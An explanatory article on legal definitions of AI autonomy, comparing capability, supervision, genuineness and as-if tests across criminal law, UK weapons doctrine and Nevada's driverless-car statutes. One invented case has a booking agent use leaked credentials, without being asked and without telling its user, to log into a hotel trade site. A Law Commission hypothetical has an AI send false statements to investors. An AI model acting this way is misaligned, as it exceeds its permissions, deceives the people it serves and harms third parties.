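# Capability or genuine understanding in legal definitions of AI autonomy

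## What autonomy, agency and intention mean in law

Legal definitions of AI autonomy are the rules that legislators, courts and standards bodies use to decide when an artificial intelligence system counts as acting on its own. These definitions can determine whether a safety law covers the system, whether anyone has committed a crime when it does damage, and whether its owner must honour a contract it made. The law has long applied their main terms, "autonomous", "agent" and "intention", to people. Engineers also apply these terms to machines, usually in a weaker sense.

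The difference became a practical problem with AI agents, systems that plan and take a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step direction. *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, gives the example of a person who tells an agent to book a holiday. The agent breaks the goal into steps, picks a destination, looks for rooms within the budget, buys the flights through a web browser and saves the boarding passes. An ordinary chatbot would only suggest an itinerary. Software that acts in the world will sometimes do things its user never asked for, which raises the legal question of whose acts they were.

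### Two senses of autonomy

In philosophy, and in the parts of law that draw on it, autonomy means self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) divides the usual requirements into two groups. Competency conditions cover capacities such as rational thought and self-control. Authenticity conditions require that the desires a person acts on be in some sense her own. In the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's influential version, she must want to have those desires and want them to move her to act. An addict who hates his craving fails that condition, even if he is skilled at satisfying it.

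Engineers use "autonomy" in a plainer sense. The University of Queensland's *Autonomy*, a short explainer from 2020, describes it as a system's ability to perform a task without real-time interaction with a human operator. Designers and operators still set the goals and the rules of conduct. The Law Commission uses the word in much the same way and gives the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat professional players of the board game Go. AlphaGo did not choose to play Go, and a human had to put the stones on the board for it, but it chose its own moves.

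The Queensland explainer treats autonomy in the philosophical sense as a very high standard, which even people fail to meet when illness or pressure impairs their decisions, and concludes that machines remain far below it. That is fair if the standard is an ideal. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates ideal autonomy from "basic" autonomy, the minimal status of being responsible and able to speak for oneself. Any sensible account of basic autonomy has to include most adults, because on some views legal responsibility depends on it. The kind of self-government that matters to a court is therefore not very demanding for a human being, though it is for a thing that may have no desires of its own.

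The engineering sense of autonomy is awkward for law too. It describes a relation between a machine and its operator, so nobody can tell from a system's technical features alone whether it is autonomous. It is also specific to particular tasks, so an aircraft may hold its course and even land without the pilot's help but still need people to refuel it. And it comes in degrees, while statutes mostly require a yes-or-no answer. The University of Queensland suggests measuring the degree either by how often a human has to step in or by how general the human's instructions can be. By the second measure, an aircraft is more autonomous if its pilot can tell it to fly from Melbourne to Brisbane than if the pilot must enter coordinates and air speeds.

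### Agents and agency

In philosophy, an agent is a being with the capacity to act, and on the standard account action is fundamentally intentional action, the kind done for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* describes a long dispute over what this requires. Realists hold that an agent must actually have the right internal states, such as beliefs and intentions, with the right contents. Under Daniel Dennett's instrumentalism, it is appropriate to attribute such states wherever doing so successfully predicts behaviour. On that view, a chess program "wants" to protect its queen if thinking so helps an opponent predict its next move. Other philosophers recognise a minimal agency that needs no mental representations. An instrumentalist judge could find an intention in a machine's conduct, while a realist judge would have to examine the machine's internal states and might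 not know what to look for.

A single phrase often combines technical and philosophical usage. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) starts from the standard definition of agency as the capacity to act intentionally, then takes autonomy to mean working with little or no human intervention after deployment. On this reading, an "autonomous agent" must meet a high standard to count as an agent but only a low one to count as autonomous.

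Lawyers also use "agent" to mean someone who acts for someone else. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, quote the definition in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American case law. Under this definition, one person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act on her behalf and under her control, and the agent agrees to do so. The agent can then bind the principal to contracts and owes her loyalty. The extent of the agent's authority depends partly on what he reasonably believes she wants. In Desai and Riedl's example, an employer tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, though others charge $100 and $75. The employer never mentioned couriers, but the assistant could reasonably believe the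 choice was authorized.

Desai and Riedl argue that software cannot enter an agency relationship because it cannot consent to one, and because the penalties that discipline a human agent have no effect on a program. They offer little argument for the point about consent, but it is consistent with the Restatement, which treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. Under current American law, therefore, an AI agent is not a legal agent.

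### Intention and the guilty mind

Most serious crimes have a mental element, called mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), as well as a physical one. The *Model Penal Code*, a template statute on which many American states have drawn, divides mens rea into four grades. To see how they differ, suppose a man burns down his own warehouse for the insurance money and the night watchman dies.

- If the watchman's death was his "conscious object", he killed purposely.
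- If he had no interest in the watchman either way but was aware that the fire was practically certain to kill him, he killed knowingly.
- If he was aware that somebody might well be inside and lit the match regardless, he killed recklessly. The Code's phrase is that he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk".
- If it never crossed his mind that the building might be occupied, and a reasonable person would have thought of it, he killed negligently, provided the lapse was a gross one.

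In the Code, "intentionally" means the same as "purposely", and the Pennsylvania General Assembly's *General requirements of culpability* uses it as the name of the highest grade of culpability. Proof of a higher grade satisfies a requirement for a lower one. If a statute specifies no grade, the prosecution must prove at least recklessness.

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness require a conscious state of mind in the defendant. Negligence does not, because the test compares what he did, and what he failed to notice, with the standard of a reasonable person. For that reason, as *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) points out, English and American law differ on whether negligence is a form of mens rea. The Code also allows offences with no mental element where the legislature plainly meant to impose absolute liability.

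Criminal law already applies to one kind of defendant that has no mind, the corporation. The Code counts a corporation as a "person" where relevant. In English law, the Law Commission explains, a company is generally guilty only if a court can attribute a human's acts and state of mind to it. When an AI system acts, there may be no human who had the relevant thought, and scholars disagree over whether to look for an intention in the machine instead. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) reports one proposal for doing so, which is to infer intention from actions that make an outcome more likely.

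### Four tests

Legal definitions in this area may use a **capability test**, which depends on what a system can do, whatever goes on inside it, or a **supervision test**, which depends on whether a human is watching, deciding or able to step in. Both appear in a single clause of the American defence authorisation act of 2018. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) identifies the act as the source of the first legal definition of AI in Congress. The clause covers systems that perform tasks in unpredictable circumstances "without significant human oversight", and also systems that can learn from experience and improve. The two tests are easy to confuse, but software that is able to run unattended keeps that ability even while an operator is supervising it.

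A **genuineness test** is met only if the system, or someone, really understands, intends or governs itself. Purpose and knowledge in criminal law are tests of this kind. So was the definition in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (JDP 0-30.2)*, a since-withdrawn military doctrine that reserved "autonomous" for systems capable of understanding. The 2018 American definition comes close by including systems "designed to think or act like a human", but that wording concerns the designers' aim, so a system could satisfy it without thinking.

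Under an **as-if test**, conduct counts if it would be a crime or a wrong had a human done it, regardless of the machine's mental state. California combined this test with a supervision test in its 2025 law on frontier models, the most capable general AI models, which legislators usually identify by the computing power used to train them. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the dangers the law covers include conduct by a model "with no meaningful human oversight" that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human".

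An invented case shows how far the four can diverge. A woman asks a booking agent for a room at a particular hotel for less than £150. The hotel's public website has nothing at that price. While searching, the agent finds a page where a travel company has carelessly left its login details for the hotel's trade website. Unprompted, the agent uses them to log in, finds a room at £120 and asks the woman to approve the payment. Her screen shows the hotel, the dates and the price, and she taps "yes".

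The agent easily passes a capability test because it planned, changed its plan when the obvious route failed, and acted on a live website. It would have passed just as easily if it had booked the room honestly, because the test doesn't measure whether anything went wrong.

Under a supervision test, the result depends on which act a judge considers. The woman decided on the payment, but nobody watched the login or was in a position to stop it. The Queensland explainer's point about tasks therefore becomes a legal problem, because a judge would find a human in charge of the booking as a whole but not of the login by itself. A word like "meaningful" gives lawyers more to argue about, since the woman approved a price without knowing how the agent had obtained it.

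The agent would probably fail a test of genuine understanding. The Law Commission reports a general view that AI models do not understand the functions they perform in the way people understand their tasks. An instrumentalist could reply that we can predict exactly what the agent did by crediting it with a wish for a cheap room and a belief that the password would work. But the login is evidence only of that belief, not of knowledge that it had no permission to use the password. If the test applies to the woman instead, she acted without purpose or knowledge because she did not know about the login. She was reckless only if she was aware that agents do this sort of thing and took the risk anyway.

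On an as-if test the answer is probably yes. A human assistant who knowingly used another firm's password to get into a website would in many countries commit an offence of unauthorised access. A court must still decide what the imaginary human knew, because an assistant who saw whose password it was would be guilty, while one who honestly took it for a public discount code might not be. The as-if test therefore keeps the mental element but applies it to an imaginary person. This is convenient because courts are used to working out what a person would have known in given circumstances, and have no comparable practice with software.

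### Where a test stands

How much these differences matter depends on the test's role in the law. A test can have one of three roles, and failing it has a different effect in each.

A law's scope definition decides which systems the law applies to. Suppose a statute requires makers of "autonomous agents" to keep a record of everything their products do, and defines such agents as systems that genuinely understand their instructions. If a booking agent falls outside that definition, its maker need not keep a record, even though the agent is just as dangerous. A hotel harmed by the agent could still seek a remedy under the general rules on contracts or computer misuse. But those rules mostly apply after something has gone wrong, whereas duties to test, record and report beforehand tend to come from statutes with scope definitions.

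A test can also be an element of an offence, which the prosecution must prove, and if it is not met, nobody may be guilty. An AI system is not a legal person and cannot stand trial, so the guilty mind has to belong to a human or a company. The Law Commission imagines a company that hands all its communications with investors to an AI system. The system learns that false statements win more investment, and sends them. No employee reads the messages. English law makes it an offence to mislead investors in this way knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know of any particular statement, so the prosecution would have to prove that it was reckless, meaning that it was aware of the risk and took it unreasonably. If the prosecution cannot prove this, there is no crime, even though investors lost money because of the false statements.

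Negligence might fill some of the gap where the legislature has made it sufficient for criminal liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) explains that negligence is hard to establish against the person who instructed the agent, because the harm must have been foreseeable and an agent may make hundreds of decisions after a single prompt. This should become easier as people learn what agents tend to do, since common knowledge raises the standard of what a user ought to foresee. The Law Commission declines to treat every such gap as a defect, since much of the harm that humans cause is not criminal either.

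Finally, these concepts bear on legal personality, the status that allows an entity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Companies have it, as do temples in India and a river in New Zealand. Theorists have suggested that an AI system should qualify according to its degree of autonomy, awareness and intentionality, and the Law Commission doubts that any present system is advanced enough. A system that doesn't qualify has no rights, and its owner remains answerable. The booking agent cannot hold money or be sued, so the hotel must pursue the woman, the maker or both. It still has to make out a case against them, because being answerable does not make them liable. One argument against granting personality is that developers would use their own systems as "liability shields". Requiring real intention for legal personality therefore keeps people answerable, although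 the same requirement in the definition of a law's scope can let them avoid that law.

### Definitions that catch too little or too much

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, describes two ways a law's definition of its scope can fail. The definition is under-inclusive if it leaves out cases the law was meant to cover, which makes the law ineffective. It is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation given the law's purpose, which violates proportionality, the principle in EU law that a measure should not go further than its objective requires.

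A legal definition based on capability can be both too broad and too narrow if it measures capability by success. For example, a law that covers any system able to achieve goals in the world would include game-playing programs, which hardly need regulating. It would also exclude a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals, even though this failure is what makes it dangerous.

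Schuett also wants definitions to be precise and practicable, meaning that people can apply them with the information they typically have. He criticizes many definitions of AI for relying on a comparison with human intelligence, which has no agreed definition. The same objection applies to "genuine understanding". An inspector can watch what the booking agent does and check whether anyone was supervising it, but it is much less clear what she would examine to find out whether it understood.

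Legal tests that require genuine understanding or intention may let capable systems escape oversight. A given law would have this effect only if a system could do the harm in question, the law's definition excluded that system because it lacked a mind, and no other rule covered the people who built or used it. Whether all three conditions have ever held at once depends on what particular statutes, courts and standards have required, and on which systems fell outside them.

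## Autonomous weapons and the British requirement of understanding

For most of the 2010s, the British armed forces had an official definition of "autonomous system" that, by their own account, no existing machine could meet. The definition appears in the Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a doctrine note, which is a document that gives officers a shared vocabulary and way of thinking about a subject. The 2011 note built on terminology from the ministry's earlier note, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2010).

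Under the British definition, an autonomous system is "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". It can use that understanding, along with what it perceives around it, to take appropriate action to bring about a desired state. It can choose between several courses of action without depending on human oversight, though a human may still oversee it. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be.

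To soldiers, "intent" means the purpose of an order. Officers explain it so that their subordinates can still serve that purpose if the plan fails. A sergeant ordered to hold a bridge until the engineers have crossed will move if he finds them crossing somewhere else. A machine that keeps guarding the empty bridge has carried out the order without understanding the intent.

The ministry contrasted this with an automated system, which responds to its sensors by following predefined rules, so anyone who knows the rules can predict its output. It expected autonomous systems to be "in effect" self-aware, with a human level of situational understanding. None of the unmanned aircraft then in service or in development qualified, including Taranis, a combat drone demonstrator being built under a £124 million contract. The ministry also expected manufacturers to sell increasingly complex systems as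 autonomous, but said these would still be automated as long as they followed rules and lacked human-level understanding.

The ministry's definition makes autonomy depend on human levels of understanding but gives no way to find out whether a machine has reached them. It could instead be read as a very demanding capability test, since the ministry also wrote that an autonomous aircraft's responses would be indistinguishable from those of a manned one, and an examiner could compare the two. On that reading, an AI agent that turns a vague instruction into a workable plan might already be getting close to autonomy.

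The Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), the doctrine that replaced the note, kept the definition almost word for word. If anything, the ministry had become more doubtful that such systems would arrive. In 2011 it had thought an armed machine would probably need artificial intelligence to judge whether an attack was proportionate, and had reported a consensus that artificial intelligence was five to fifteen years away. By 2017 it thought fully autonomous weapons were unlikely to exist for many years, "if at all".

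### The ministry's reasons

The ministry first defined "automated" and "autonomous" because manufacturers and academics used the words interchangeably, sometimes about the same aircraft. No definition would satisfy everybody, so the military chose a simple one for its own use. The ministry added that the difference between the two words had moral, ethical and legal implications. By 2017 it was complaining of "inaccurate reporting and misleading debate" and explaining that British policy on autonomous weapons, and the British reading of international law, depended on how it defined them.

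In 2011 the Ministry of Defence suggested that officers talking to the media say "remotely piloted aircraft" instead of "unmanned aircraft", because an uninformed audience might otherwise worry about how much control people had over the aircraft.

The best argument for the definition is that it stops commanders from blaming the machine. The Ministry of Defence held that legal responsibility for a military act stays with the last person who ordered it. If "autonomous" is kept for something with a mind of its own, and every weapon is merely automated, then some human set each weapon's rules and limits. In its 2017 doctrine, the ministry promised that British weapons would always be under human control, and pointed out that a person sets the parameters even when a defensive weapon runs in automatic mode. But commanders stay responsible because of the promise of human control, and the ministry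 could have made the same promise about weapons it called autonomous.

The ministry also doubted that anyone would want such weapons. It thought that commanders and politicians would be reluctant to buy a machine that limited their own decisions, and that more automation, rather than autonomy, would improve the forces.

The Ministry of Defence did not keep to its own definition of autonomy in the 2011 note. It classed two weapons as fully automated: Phalanx, a gun that can fire on incoming missiles without waiting for an order, and C-RAM, a development of Phalanx that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. A few pages later it called C-RAM an autonomous weapon system. It also wrote that "a degree of autonomous operation is probably achievable now" where targets are easy to tell apart, although no machine could yet be autonomous under its definition. When the ministry wasn't defining the word,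 it seems to have used it as engineers do.

### "Clearly out of step"

In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which had heard from more than 200 witnesses over ten months, asked the government to change its definition. The committee called the British wording "clearly out of step" with the definitions used by other countries. According to PoliticsHome's *Government risks ‘stumbling into dangerous territory’ over the use of ‘killer robots’*, those countries included the United States and most of NATO. Army Technology reported that the committee recommended wording "the same, or similar, as that used by the rest of the world".

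The peers gave two reasons. The first was diplomatic, since a country with a private definition could hardly help others agree on a common one. The second was that Britain might drift into increasingly autonomous weapons without deciding to, because its terms would not reflect the change. Article 36's *Lords AI committee* reports that the peers wanted a new definition within eight months.

Article 36 is a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that requires states to check that new weapons are lawful. It wants a treaty against weapons that attack without meaningful human control, so it had a stake in the argument. In *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, the group objected that the British definition put the problem so far in the future that computers could repeatedly make targeting choices without meeting the definition. Designers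 don't need to claim that a targeting program "understands" its operator, so weapons "on the cusp" of use would escape international scrutiny. In *Shifting definitions* (2018), the group added that the statement "we have no plans to develop or acquire such weapons" could sound progressive while placing no limit on what Britain developed.

This reasoning is hard to fault, since a promise not to build something that no one can build doesn't limit what Britain can build. But the ministry had separately promised human control, so it doesn't follow that Britain had no limits. Article 36 complained that the ministry had never explained what human control required, beyond a person setting the machine's parameters.

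Ministers rejected the calls for a new definition that same April. A month later, the Ministry of Defence published *Human-machine teaming* (2018), a concept note with a short annex on the meaning of autonomy. The ministry now distinguished the engineering sense of the word, which can cover even a landmine, from the sense common in legal and ethical debate, which it thought was arguably "reserved for sentient entities". It held that no machine had the second kind of autonomy or would have it in the foreseeable future. It thought that autonomy was often more useful as a relative term for how much of a given task people leave to the machine.

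Although the old definition stayed in the glossary, Article 36 welcomed the annex as a subtle shift. It also advised Britain not to rush into a new definition, which its allies in Parliament might not have expected. It wanted the government to say what control a human must have over the choice of a target at a particular place and time. The critics of the genuineness test were thus asking for a supervision test more than a capability test.

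### Declining to define

The Defence AI Strategy of June 2022 described autonomy as a scale, like the automation levels engineers use for cars. A policy statement published with it, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, introduced the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement" for what Britain would require in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A witness to a second Lords inquiry in 2023, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, thought the phrase promising, though nobody had yet worked out what it meant. The witness also said that the government had been "visibly uncomfortable" with the expression "autonomous weapons systems".

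That inquiry, by a committee on AI in weapon systems, found that Britain now had no operational definition of autonomous weapons, and proposed two, neither of which mentions understanding. A "fully" autonomous weapon would be able to find, choose and attack targets with lethal force on its own once an operator had switched it on. A "partially" autonomous weapon would have some decision-making autonomy in such functions.

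In February 2024 the government refused to adopt the House of Lords committee's definitions. In *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), the Ministry of Defence argued that campaigners tend to treat any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning whatever it covers, and that adversaries would ignore such a treaty while using it to hold back more responsible countries. The ministry also objected that the committee's wording depends on what a system *can* do, so it would cover a weapon whose controls never let it act alone. This objection applies to capability tests in general. The ministry preferred to look at human involvement across a system's whole life, from design and testing to use and any later investigation.

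The point about capability is correct, but it matters only if a definition leads to a ban. The United States has had an official definition of this kind since 2012 without banning the weapons it covers or signing a treaty against them. The ministry's alternative also has a weakness, because if human involvement can come at any stage of a weapon's life, nearly every weapon has some. The committee had already warned that a minimum is hard to set.

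Peers debated the refusal that April. In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report Debate* (2024), one speaker complained of having to guess at the government's thinking. The speaker understood the government to be using NATO's definition of "autonomous", which covers a system that decides and acts to accomplish desired goals within defined parameters, possibly in unpredictable ways. That definition left several terms unexplained, including "goals" and "desired". Earl Attlee, a Conservative, was relaxed about the refusal because any definition might exclude unforeseen developments. His worry is fair, but the 2011 definition had also excluded developments that its drafters foresaw. The minister replied, according to Parallel Parliament, that international humanitarian law already governed these weapons and that a quick treaty would be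 "a gift to our adversaries".

The refusal appears to stand in late 2026, but the armed forces have stopped avoiding the word "autonomous". The 2018 concept note used the abbreviation RAS for "remote and automated systems". In the British Army's own approach (2022), it stands for "robotics and autonomous systems". In its strategy for drones that work alongside crewed aircraft, the RAF declares "a clear intent to further develop autonomy" and describes the technology as ready now.

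### One munition under four definitions

A hypothetical weapon shows how much the choice of definition matters. A loitering munition is a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. Suppose an officer launches one to destroy tanks in ten square kilometres of farmland. Its software has learned to recognise tanks from thousands of photographs. The officer can call off the attack by radio, but enemy jamming soon cuts the link. Twenty minutes later the munition matches a vehicle to what it has learned and dives. The officer finds out which vehicle it was from another drone's video.

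The munition is not autonomous under the British wording of 2011, which requires understanding. It chose a course of action without depending on a human, so it would probably have qualified without that requirement. But it does not understand why anyone wants the tanks destroyed, and it would have dived even if the crews had just surrendered.

The munition isn't obviously automated either. Nobody wrote down the rules by which its software recognises a tank, and the officer could not have predicted which vehicle it would hit. The Ministry of Defence conceded that predictability is likely to fall as missions and surroundings become more complex. The munition counts as automated only by default, because it lacks human-level understanding. The doctrine's classification of aircraft might not cover it at all, since the ministry excluded from "unmanned aircraft" anything whose main job was to deliver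 a warhead and that was not designed to return.

The American definition is in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It covers a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The munition meets this definition because the launch activates it, its software selects the vehicle, its warhead engages the vehicle, and the officer has nothing more to do. It would still meet the definition with a working radio link, because the directive expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The 2023 revision removed "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person.

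A manufacturer could still argue that the weapon is only "semi-autonomous", which the directive defines as engaging only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. On this argument, the officer selected a group, namely the tanks on that farmland. The classification matters because the directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use, while semi-autonomous ones generally do not need that approval.

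The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, leaves less room for this argument. Its 2021 position covers weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. The Red Cross explains that, after launch, such a weapon triggers its own strike when its sensors detect something that fits a general target profile, so the user does not choose, or even know, the exact target, time or place. "Tanks on that farmland" is a profile, and the officer knew none of those three things, so the munition is autonomous under this definition. The definition arguably covers landmines too. That breadth would be unreasonable in a ban, but the Red Cross proposes banning only weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict and those that target people, and restricting the rest.

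China instead listed five features of lethal autonomous weapons in a 2018 paper for the UN talks. In 2022 it applied the same list to what it called "unacceptable" autonomous weapons.

| Feature | What it means | The munition |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Enough explosive, or other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy | No human intervention or control during the entire task | Doubtful, since the officer could call it off at first |
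| Impossibility of termination | No way to stop it once it has started | No by design, though jamming had this effect |
| Indiscriminate effect | It kills regardless of conditions, situation or target | No, because it looks for tanks |
| Evolution | It learns by itself and outgrows human expectations | No |

On the natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five features. The munition falls far short of that, and hardly any weapon would qualify, because no commander wants a device that kills at random and cannot be stopped, and the law of armed conflict already forbids indiscriminate weapons. China could exclude practically every real weapon from the unacceptable category just by combining conditions, none of which concerns whether the machine understands anything.

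A strictly worded capability test can also have that effect. According to an American planning document quoted in Route Fifty's *DOD's roadmap to integrated unmanned systems* (2018), the Pentagon had no autonomous weapon able to "search for, identify, track, select, and engage targets" without an operator's input. Yet American warships had carried Phalanx for decades, and it counts under the directive as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

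### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The advocacy group Article 36 observed in 2017 that the British definition had won little support there, and it has not appeared in the negotiators' working draft, the "rolling text". The 2025 draft describes such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify and/or select a target, and engage it, without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

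The munition fits this description, and the words "and/or" may matter. Even if the officer "selected" the tanks by naming a type of vehicle and an area, the software still had to identify a tank, so the manufacturer's argument under the American directive would probably fail here.

The draft did not become law at the November 2026 conference. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), delegates agreed on 21 November only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it would be binding. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for weakening the text. The UN's disarmament chief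 called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might view it less favourably.

The United States has one of the broadest definitions of an autonomous weapon, yet activists still count it among the main obstacles to a treaty. So a realistic definition does not by itself make a government willing to accept limits. The British definition was at most a small part of the reason more than a decade of talks has produced so little.

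### What Britain built

Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. These were reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in that war from a weapon with no human involvement. Under Britain's 2011 definition, the drone would have been automated rather than autonomous unless it could understand its commanders' intent.

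Britain plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. It has signed an agreement with Ukraine that lets it train military AI on battlefield data, and another with the United States on AI and autonomy. It is working on a Digital Targeting Web, which RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* describes as a way to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the forces so they can find and attack targets faster. In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) raises concerns about human control over such plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm.

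It is difficult to trace any of this to the 2011 wording. Phalanx entered service in the 1980s, long before the definition. The ministry's stated policy in 2011 was that it did not intend to develop systems without human intervention in the chain of command over weapons, whether or not the machine understood anything. The ministry also thought that letting an aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be only "a small technical step", and entirely legal if the system properly applied the law of armed conflict. By its own account, it held back because proving that software could judge proportionality and tell civilians from soldiers would be difficult and expensive.

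Weapons that fell outside the definition were still subject to law. The Geneva Conventions' first additional protocol obliges Britain to review every new weapon, whatever the ministry calls it. Before an attack, someone must verify that the target is military and take precautions to spare civilians. Because these rules still applied, the weapons did not escape oversight, but that oversight was not very independent. The lawyers who review British weapons work at the ministry's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, which also wrote the definition. Parliament and foreign governments, which were told that Britain had no plans for autonomous weapons, had less information.

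The wording therefore seems to have changed what Britain discussed and promised more than what it built. If the ministry had defined autonomy as the Americans do, it could not have said that it had no autonomous weapons without first getting rid of Phalanx. Its conduct in 2024 suggests that it would not have accepted real limits instead, because when the Lords offered it a definition that actual weapons could meet, it declined to adopt any definition.

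## Driverless cars and the question of who is driving

The first American statute on driverless cars, which Nevada passed in June 2011, compared machines with people, as the British doctrine on weapons did. *NRS 482A.020* in the Nevada Revised Statutes (2011) defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to "enable a machine to duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". It defined an autonomous vehicle as one that used artificial intelligence, sensors and GPS coordinates to drive itself without a human operator's "active intervention", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Nevada authorizes driverless cars (like the ones at Google)* (2011). The definition mattered because the act, which Blackman (2012) reproduces in *Nevada's Autonomous Car Law*, required state officials to set insurance requirements and safety standards for these vehicles and to confine testing to particular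 areas.

Mimicking people is a less demanding standard than understanding them. Nevada in effect used a capability test, with human behaviour as the measure, and added a supervision test. That measure is too broad, because many machines do things people used to do. An automatic gearbox, for example, changes gear much as a driver would.

Calo (2014), in *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission*, called the definition "one of the first errors due to lack of expertise" in robot law. Because a crash-avoidance system brakes in place of the driver, the definition would have imposed heavy obligations on cars already on sale, and Nevada had to replace it. The criticism is a little unfair, because Calo describes the definition as covering any substitution of artificial intelligence for a human operator, but the act also required that the car "drive itself", which a car with only automatic braking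 does not do. Nevada's Department of Motor Vehicles had also issued a regulation that excluded driver-assistance systems from the term. The definition was over-inclusive as written, but few if any carmakers seem to have been harmed by it.

Carmakers still wanted the definition changed. The Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Senate Committee on Transportation* (2013) record their trade association telling senators that a new definition would exclude features then on sale, such as emergency braking. The association also wanted anyone testing a driverless car to post a $5 million bond instead of $1 million, partly to stop "laypeople" from building such cars in their garages. So the established manufacturers kept their existing products out of the law and made it more expensive for newcomers to enter the field.

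The new wording, *NRS 482A.025* in the Nevada Revised Statutes (2014), covers technology that "has the capability to drive the motor vehicle" without a human operator's "active control or monitoring". It excludes listed driver-assistance systems, including adaptive cruise control and lane keeping, unless one of them, "alone or in combination with any other system", lets the car drive without that control or monitoring. The definition of an autonomous vehicle no longer included the human comparison, although the old entry for "artificial intelligence" was still in the code in 2015.

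The 2013 test combines capability with supervision. It depends on whether the car could drive without a supervisor, whether or not one is present. But almost any car with cruise control and lane keeping can travel some distance unwatched. The legislature presumably meant a car that could do so with reasonable safety, but it didn't include that condition in the test.

### The six levels

Nevada dropped this wording too in 2017. The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 69* (2017) defines an autonomous vehicle as one with a system designed to work at level 3, 4 or 5 of SAE J3016, a classification from an association of engineers. The Nevada Revised Statutes (2024) still rely on that classification.

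SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current edition of J3016, sets out how each level of automation divides what it calls the dynamic driving task between the system and a person. The task consists of steering, controlling speed, and watching the road and responding to what happens there, but not choosing the destination.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
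|---|---|---|
| 0: no driving automation | Nothing sustained, though it may give warnings or brake in an emergency | Drives |
| 1: driver assistance | Steers or controls speed, but not both | Does everything else and supervises |
| 2: partial | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in whenever necessary |
| 3: conditional | Does all the driving, in limited conditions | May stop watching, but must take over when the system asks |
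| 4: high | Does all the driving in limited conditions, and reaches a safe state by itself if something fails | Travels as a passenger, and may sleep |
| 5: full | Does the same wherever a typical human driver could reasonably drive | Travels as a passenger, and may sleep |

For most laws, the important step is from level 2 to level 3. On a clear motorway, a car at either level may stay in its lane and keep its distance equally well. At level 2, the driver has to watch the road in case the system misses something. At level 3, she can read a book until the system alerts her to take over, although she should notice an obvious fault such as a broken suspension. At level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over.

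SAE International insists that a higher level of automation does not mean better technology. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, because nothing gets in their way. A level 3 car that copes with rain and mixed traffic on an open road is much harder to build. Researchers have since proposed comparable levels for software agents.

### Why engineers avoid "autonomous"

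SAE International's standard advises against using "autonomous" to describe driving automation at any level. In robotics, the word originally meant that a system had the ability and authority to make its own decisions. People later broadened it to cover everything an automated car does, and some now use it only for level 5 while others use it for every level. The word also leaves unclear whether a car depends on outside help, such as data from other vehicles. SAE International considers "cooperative" a better term for cars that do.

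SAE International's last reason for dropping the word "autonomous" is legal. To a lawyer the word suggests self-government, and even the most advanced driving systems "are not 'self-governing'", because they follow algorithms and obey their users. SAE classified existing systems without using the word. The British Ministry of Defence thought much the same of its aircraft but reserved the word for some future machine. Nevada's legislators adopted SAE's levels but kept the term "autonomous vehicle", which does no harm as long as people read the definition.

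### A level is a job description

SAE International states that levels of driving automation are "assigned, rather than measured", because no set of tests could settle a car's level conclusively. The level reflects what the manufacturer designed the feature to do and the role its instructions give the user. Users keep that role even when they neglect it, so a person who ignores the road at level 1 is still the driver, and a person who falls asleep at level 3 is still expected to take over.

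Equally capable systems can be classified at different levels of automation. Suppose two carmakers buy the same software, which drives well on motorways and can give ten seconds' warning before it reaches the limits of what it can handle. One tells its customers to keep their eyes on the road at all times, while the other tells them they may watch a film until the warning sounds. The first car is at level 2 and the second at level 3, even if they crash equally often.

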